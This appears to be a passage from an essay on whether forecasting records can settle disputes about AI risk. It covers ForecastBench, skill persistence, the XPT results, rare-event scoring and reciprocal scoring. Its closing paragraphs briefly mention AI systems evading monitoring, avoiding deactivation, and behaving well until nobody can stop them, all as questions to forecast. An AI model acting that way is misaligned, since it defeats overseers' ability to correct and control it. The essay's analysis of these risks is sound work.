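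A tie on ForecastBench may also overstate how well AI systems forecast. The superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where fast access to data matters more than judgement. With so many entries, one will eventually come top by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects these objections from superforecasters who took part in a LEAP survey. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objections are sound. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly the ones with the shortest time limits.

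Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* compares 527 entries with that price and finds that 437 were significantly less accurate, so those systems would have done better to repeat it. A system that repeats the price will score well, but its forecast gives two people who disagree no information beyond the price itself.

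This would also be a problem in the debate about AI risk. A language model's training data includes the surveys, the scenarios and the arguments on both sides, so if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it may be repeating the median of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Sceptics could also suspect the company that trained the model of exaggerating what AI will do, while people worried about AI could suspect the company of playing down the danger. Success on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee success on another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one of the stronger systems, warns that superforecasters' skill does not necessarily carry over from one field to another, and criticises the main tests of AI forecasters for showing little about performance in particular fields.

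These objections are weaker for questions about AI that resolve by a set date, such as next year's benchmark scores or revenues, because the answers soon arrive. Maya and Tom could choose a system together, record its forecasts on fifty such questions beside their own, and compare scores at the end of the year. If the system beat them both, each would have a reason to move towards its next set of forecasts. If Tom beat the system, Maya would have better evidence than his word that he knows something about the pace of AI that she doesn't.

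## Whether short-range accuracy supports long-range claims

If Tom beats Maya on fifty questions about next year's AI benchmarks and revenues, she has a reason to trust his forecasts for the year after. It is less clear that she has a reason to trust his 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe decades from now. For that, Tom's score would have to reflect skill rather than luck, and the skill would have to carry over from benchmarks and revenues to catastrophes, and from one-year forecasts to forecasts decades ahead.

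### Does forecasting skill last?

Forecasting skill lasts, at least within one subject. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed two seasons of a contest that a US intelligence research agency ran in 2018 and 2019. The questions were mostly geopolitical, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election, and stayed open for two to three months on average. For each season, the researchers compared people's accuracy on the first half of the questions to resolve with their accuracy on the second half.

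The correlation between scores in the two halves was 0.36 to 0.40 among 326 volunteers in the first season, depending on the adjustment for the difficulty and timing of forecasts. Among 547 paid participants in the second season, it was 0.54 to 0.66. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scored one standard deviation above average in the first half would typically score 0.4 standard deviations above average in the second. Much, though not all, of a good score is therefore luck.

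Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than a forecaster's other qualities. Reasoning scores, education and similar traits explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between the volunteers. Once 80 questions had resolved, a model that also used the volunteers' past accuracy and activity explained 57% of the differences on the remaining questions. Giving proven forecasters more weight lowered the crowd's Brier score by up to 13% in the first season and 5% in the second.

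A short record is still unreliable. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in the original superforecasting tournament, says it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, so Maya and Tom's fifty may be too few. Himmelstein and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold in other fields. They suspect that past performance would be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well, but they did not test this.

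### No correlation in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge which long-term estimates to trust. It compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor concerned people can therefore claim that the tournament's better forecasters were more likely to share their view.

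The result is good evidence against a strong relationship but not against a weak one. A few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any correlation with skill look smaller than it is. Suppose the XPT scores were about as reliable as those in the first season of the 2018 contest, where the two halves correlated at about 0.4. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would then appear as about 0.2 × √0.4, or 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, an observed correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study would probably miss a true correlation of 0.2. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32, which the study would almost certainly detect.

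A correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates also shows only whether better forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the true risk were 1%, the best forecasters all answered between 0.5% and 2%, and the worst were scattered equally far above and below. The better forecasters would be much closer to the truth, yet the correlation would be zero. To detect this pattern, an analyst would have to compare the spread of estimates at each level of skill, and even a narrow spread among the best forecasters might only mean that they shared a mistake.

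The 38 questions also covered several subjects, including hydrogen, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. How well a forecaster predicts the price of hydrogen may have little to do with how well she understands AI, and a score based on the AI questions alone would depend much more on luck because there are fewer of them.

### Can scores expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a much longer record would not help either. In their example, one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first forecaster may be slightly better on everyday events and still vastly overestimate rare ones, because rare events contribute so little to the scores.

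They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but for her to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G, they would each need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

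These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so each one's average score depends heavily on luck with ordinary events, which hides the tiny effect of G's habit. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage is roughly ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, which gives 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

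If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. They give the same forecast for every event with a probability of at least 1%, so they get the same score on it. The following calculation, which is not in the essay, uses the logarithmic score to work out how many shared questions they would need.

Take an event whose true probability p is below ε. If it doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it happens, she loses ln(ε/p) to him. Her expected gain is therefore about

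(ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p)

For an event with a probability of 0.1%, she gains about 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 if it does, for an average gain of about 0.007. Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, the expected gain is ε/2 − ε/4, or ε/4. Nearly all the variance comes from the few events that happen, so it is about the average of p × (ln(ε/p))², which is also ε/4. Only a fraction ε of all questions have probabilities this low, so across all questions the mean and the variance of the difference are both about ε²/4.

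After N questions, F's expected lead is N × ε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve, she has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. This requires

N = (2 × 1.645/ε)²

which is about 110,000 for ε = 0.01. If the organisers ask only about events with probabilities below 1%, the mean and variance are each ε/4, and about 1,100 questions are enough. The same method gives slightly lower figures for the Brier score.

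| Score | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions | Same questions, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 110,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 80,000 | about 800 |

The bell curve is a rough approximation here, because only five or six of the 1,100 unlikely events should happen. Counting these events individually raises the logarithmic figures to about 140,000 and 1,400. F would also usually be ahead after ten such questions, but only because none of the events had happened. A reckless forecaster who gave every event 0% would then be ahead of both. The longer record is necessary to distinguish good judgement about small risks from a habit of dismissing them.

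Narayanan and Kapoor concede that readers could quibble with their assumptions, but conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". This is too strong for a general habit like G's, which an organiser could detect with a large, well-chosen set of shared questions.

Such a set would still be hard to assemble. The XPT had 172 questions, and the organisers would need over a thousand independent questions about rare events alone. Smaller risks would require even more. If G's minimum were 0.1%, they would need about 11,000 questions on events with probabilities below 0.1%. Real forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, so F would make errors that could hide her advantage.

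Simulations might make up for some of the missing questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest letting forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A designer can know the true probabilities in a simulation and run it thousands of times, which could show whether a forecaster habitually rounds small risks up to 1%.

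A good result in a simulation would not show that the same person was right about AI. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His success with elections is no reason to believe him. The case of AI is less extreme because people have some evidence about it, but someone who judges flood risk perfectly could still badly misjudge the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

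### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about that year. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a reward that organisers can pay immediately. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. The XPT also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

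The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to aim for the truth, because their best strategy is then to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, careless answers can be as stable as careful ones. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues exclude the careless answers by assuming that at least one person always does serious work, that the others know this,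 and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, since superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT still disagreed widely after four months of work.

Reciprocal scoring did well in a test with questions that resolved quickly. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups, which offered prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

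| Basis of the prize | People | Error of best estimates | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching what happened | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate in their best estimates as people who tried to match the outcome, and only slightly worse across the full range. Both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. But everyone could look up recent figures for these quantities, and the forecasts covered less than four weeks.

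A second study in August 2020 was closer to a real policy debate. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under each of 13 policies, assuming the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. An ordinary conditional forecast could have made mask mandates look harmful, just as it can make AI bans look dangerous, because governments are most likely to require masks when deaths are high. Reciprocal scoring gave the forecasters a reason to try even though nobody can check most of their answers.

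The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast of deaths without any of the policies was about 280,000 for 2020, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost three times as many people had died by the end of September. These were among the few forecasts that could be checked against events, and both were much too low even though the teams had an incentive to work carefully. Agreement between teams that read the same news and studies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

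Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes given answers that differed from their true beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

On AI risk, reciprocal scoring could pull people away from their own views much more strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict one another. They doubt that further research reveals much about extinction from AI, and forecasters can now look up the medians from the XPT. Suppose Maya, whose credence is 20%, expects the other group's median to be the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction. If she cares only about the prize, she will answer 0.38%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as stating her own view, her best compromise is (20% + 3 × 0.38%)/4, or about 5%. Estimates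 could converge this way in each new tournament without anyone learning anything about AI.

Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for both their own credence and their prediction of the other group's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call this shadowing. Maya could then give 20% as her first answer and 0.38% as her second, and readers would see that she disagrees with the consensus she predicts. But the reward would apply only to the second answer, so her 20% would be as untested as before.

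Predicting opponents' views may be a better use of the method in this debate. If Maya had to predict the median sceptic's credence after a serious AI incident, and Tom had to predict the median concerned researcher's, their scores would show how well each understood the other side, though not which side was right. Neither would gain by moving towards a consensus.

### AI questions that could connect the two

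A forecasting record on AI questions is more relevant to the long-range dispute than a record on elections or oil prices, but only if the questions concern what the two sides disagree about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend groups of early signs that correlate strongly with the long-range outcome and weakly with each other. AI benchmarks do poorly on the second requirement because their scores tend to rise together.

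The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 are more varied, covering labour-force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and software's share of the US economy. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecasts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. The 2030 results will also give the Forecasting Research Institute a first test of whether people who were accurate over two or three years remain accurate over eight.

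Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, but warn that milestones can mean less than their names suggest. When they wrote their essay, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. They agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, but they thought such performance gave policymakers very little information. They would rather see forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or of military spending on AI, though these are harder to define.

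Even perfect forecasts of AI capabilities would leave much of the dispute unresolved, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed mainly about what would happen after AI systems had done serious damage. The most relevant questions are therefore about control, such as whether METR finds that models can acquire resources and avoid deactivation, how often monitoring catches systems that try to evade it, and how quickly developers contain the ones that succeed.

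Suppose Tom expects developers to regain control within a week in 90% of serious incidents, and Maya expects this in 60%. If developers regain control that quickly in nine of the next ten incidents, and the incidents are independent, the likelihood ratio is about 10 to 1 in favour of Tom's view. Maya could still reply, like Carlsmith, that a more capable system would behave well until nobody could stop it. That may be true, but if she raises it only after the results favour Tom, he will suspect that no result could change her mind. She could say beforehand that nine successes out of ten would lower her credence in catastrophe from 20% to 15%. To be consistent, she would also have to name a worse result that would raise it. If Tom did the same for his 1% credence in catastrophe, each would know how much the other thought the next ten incidents could show about the long run.
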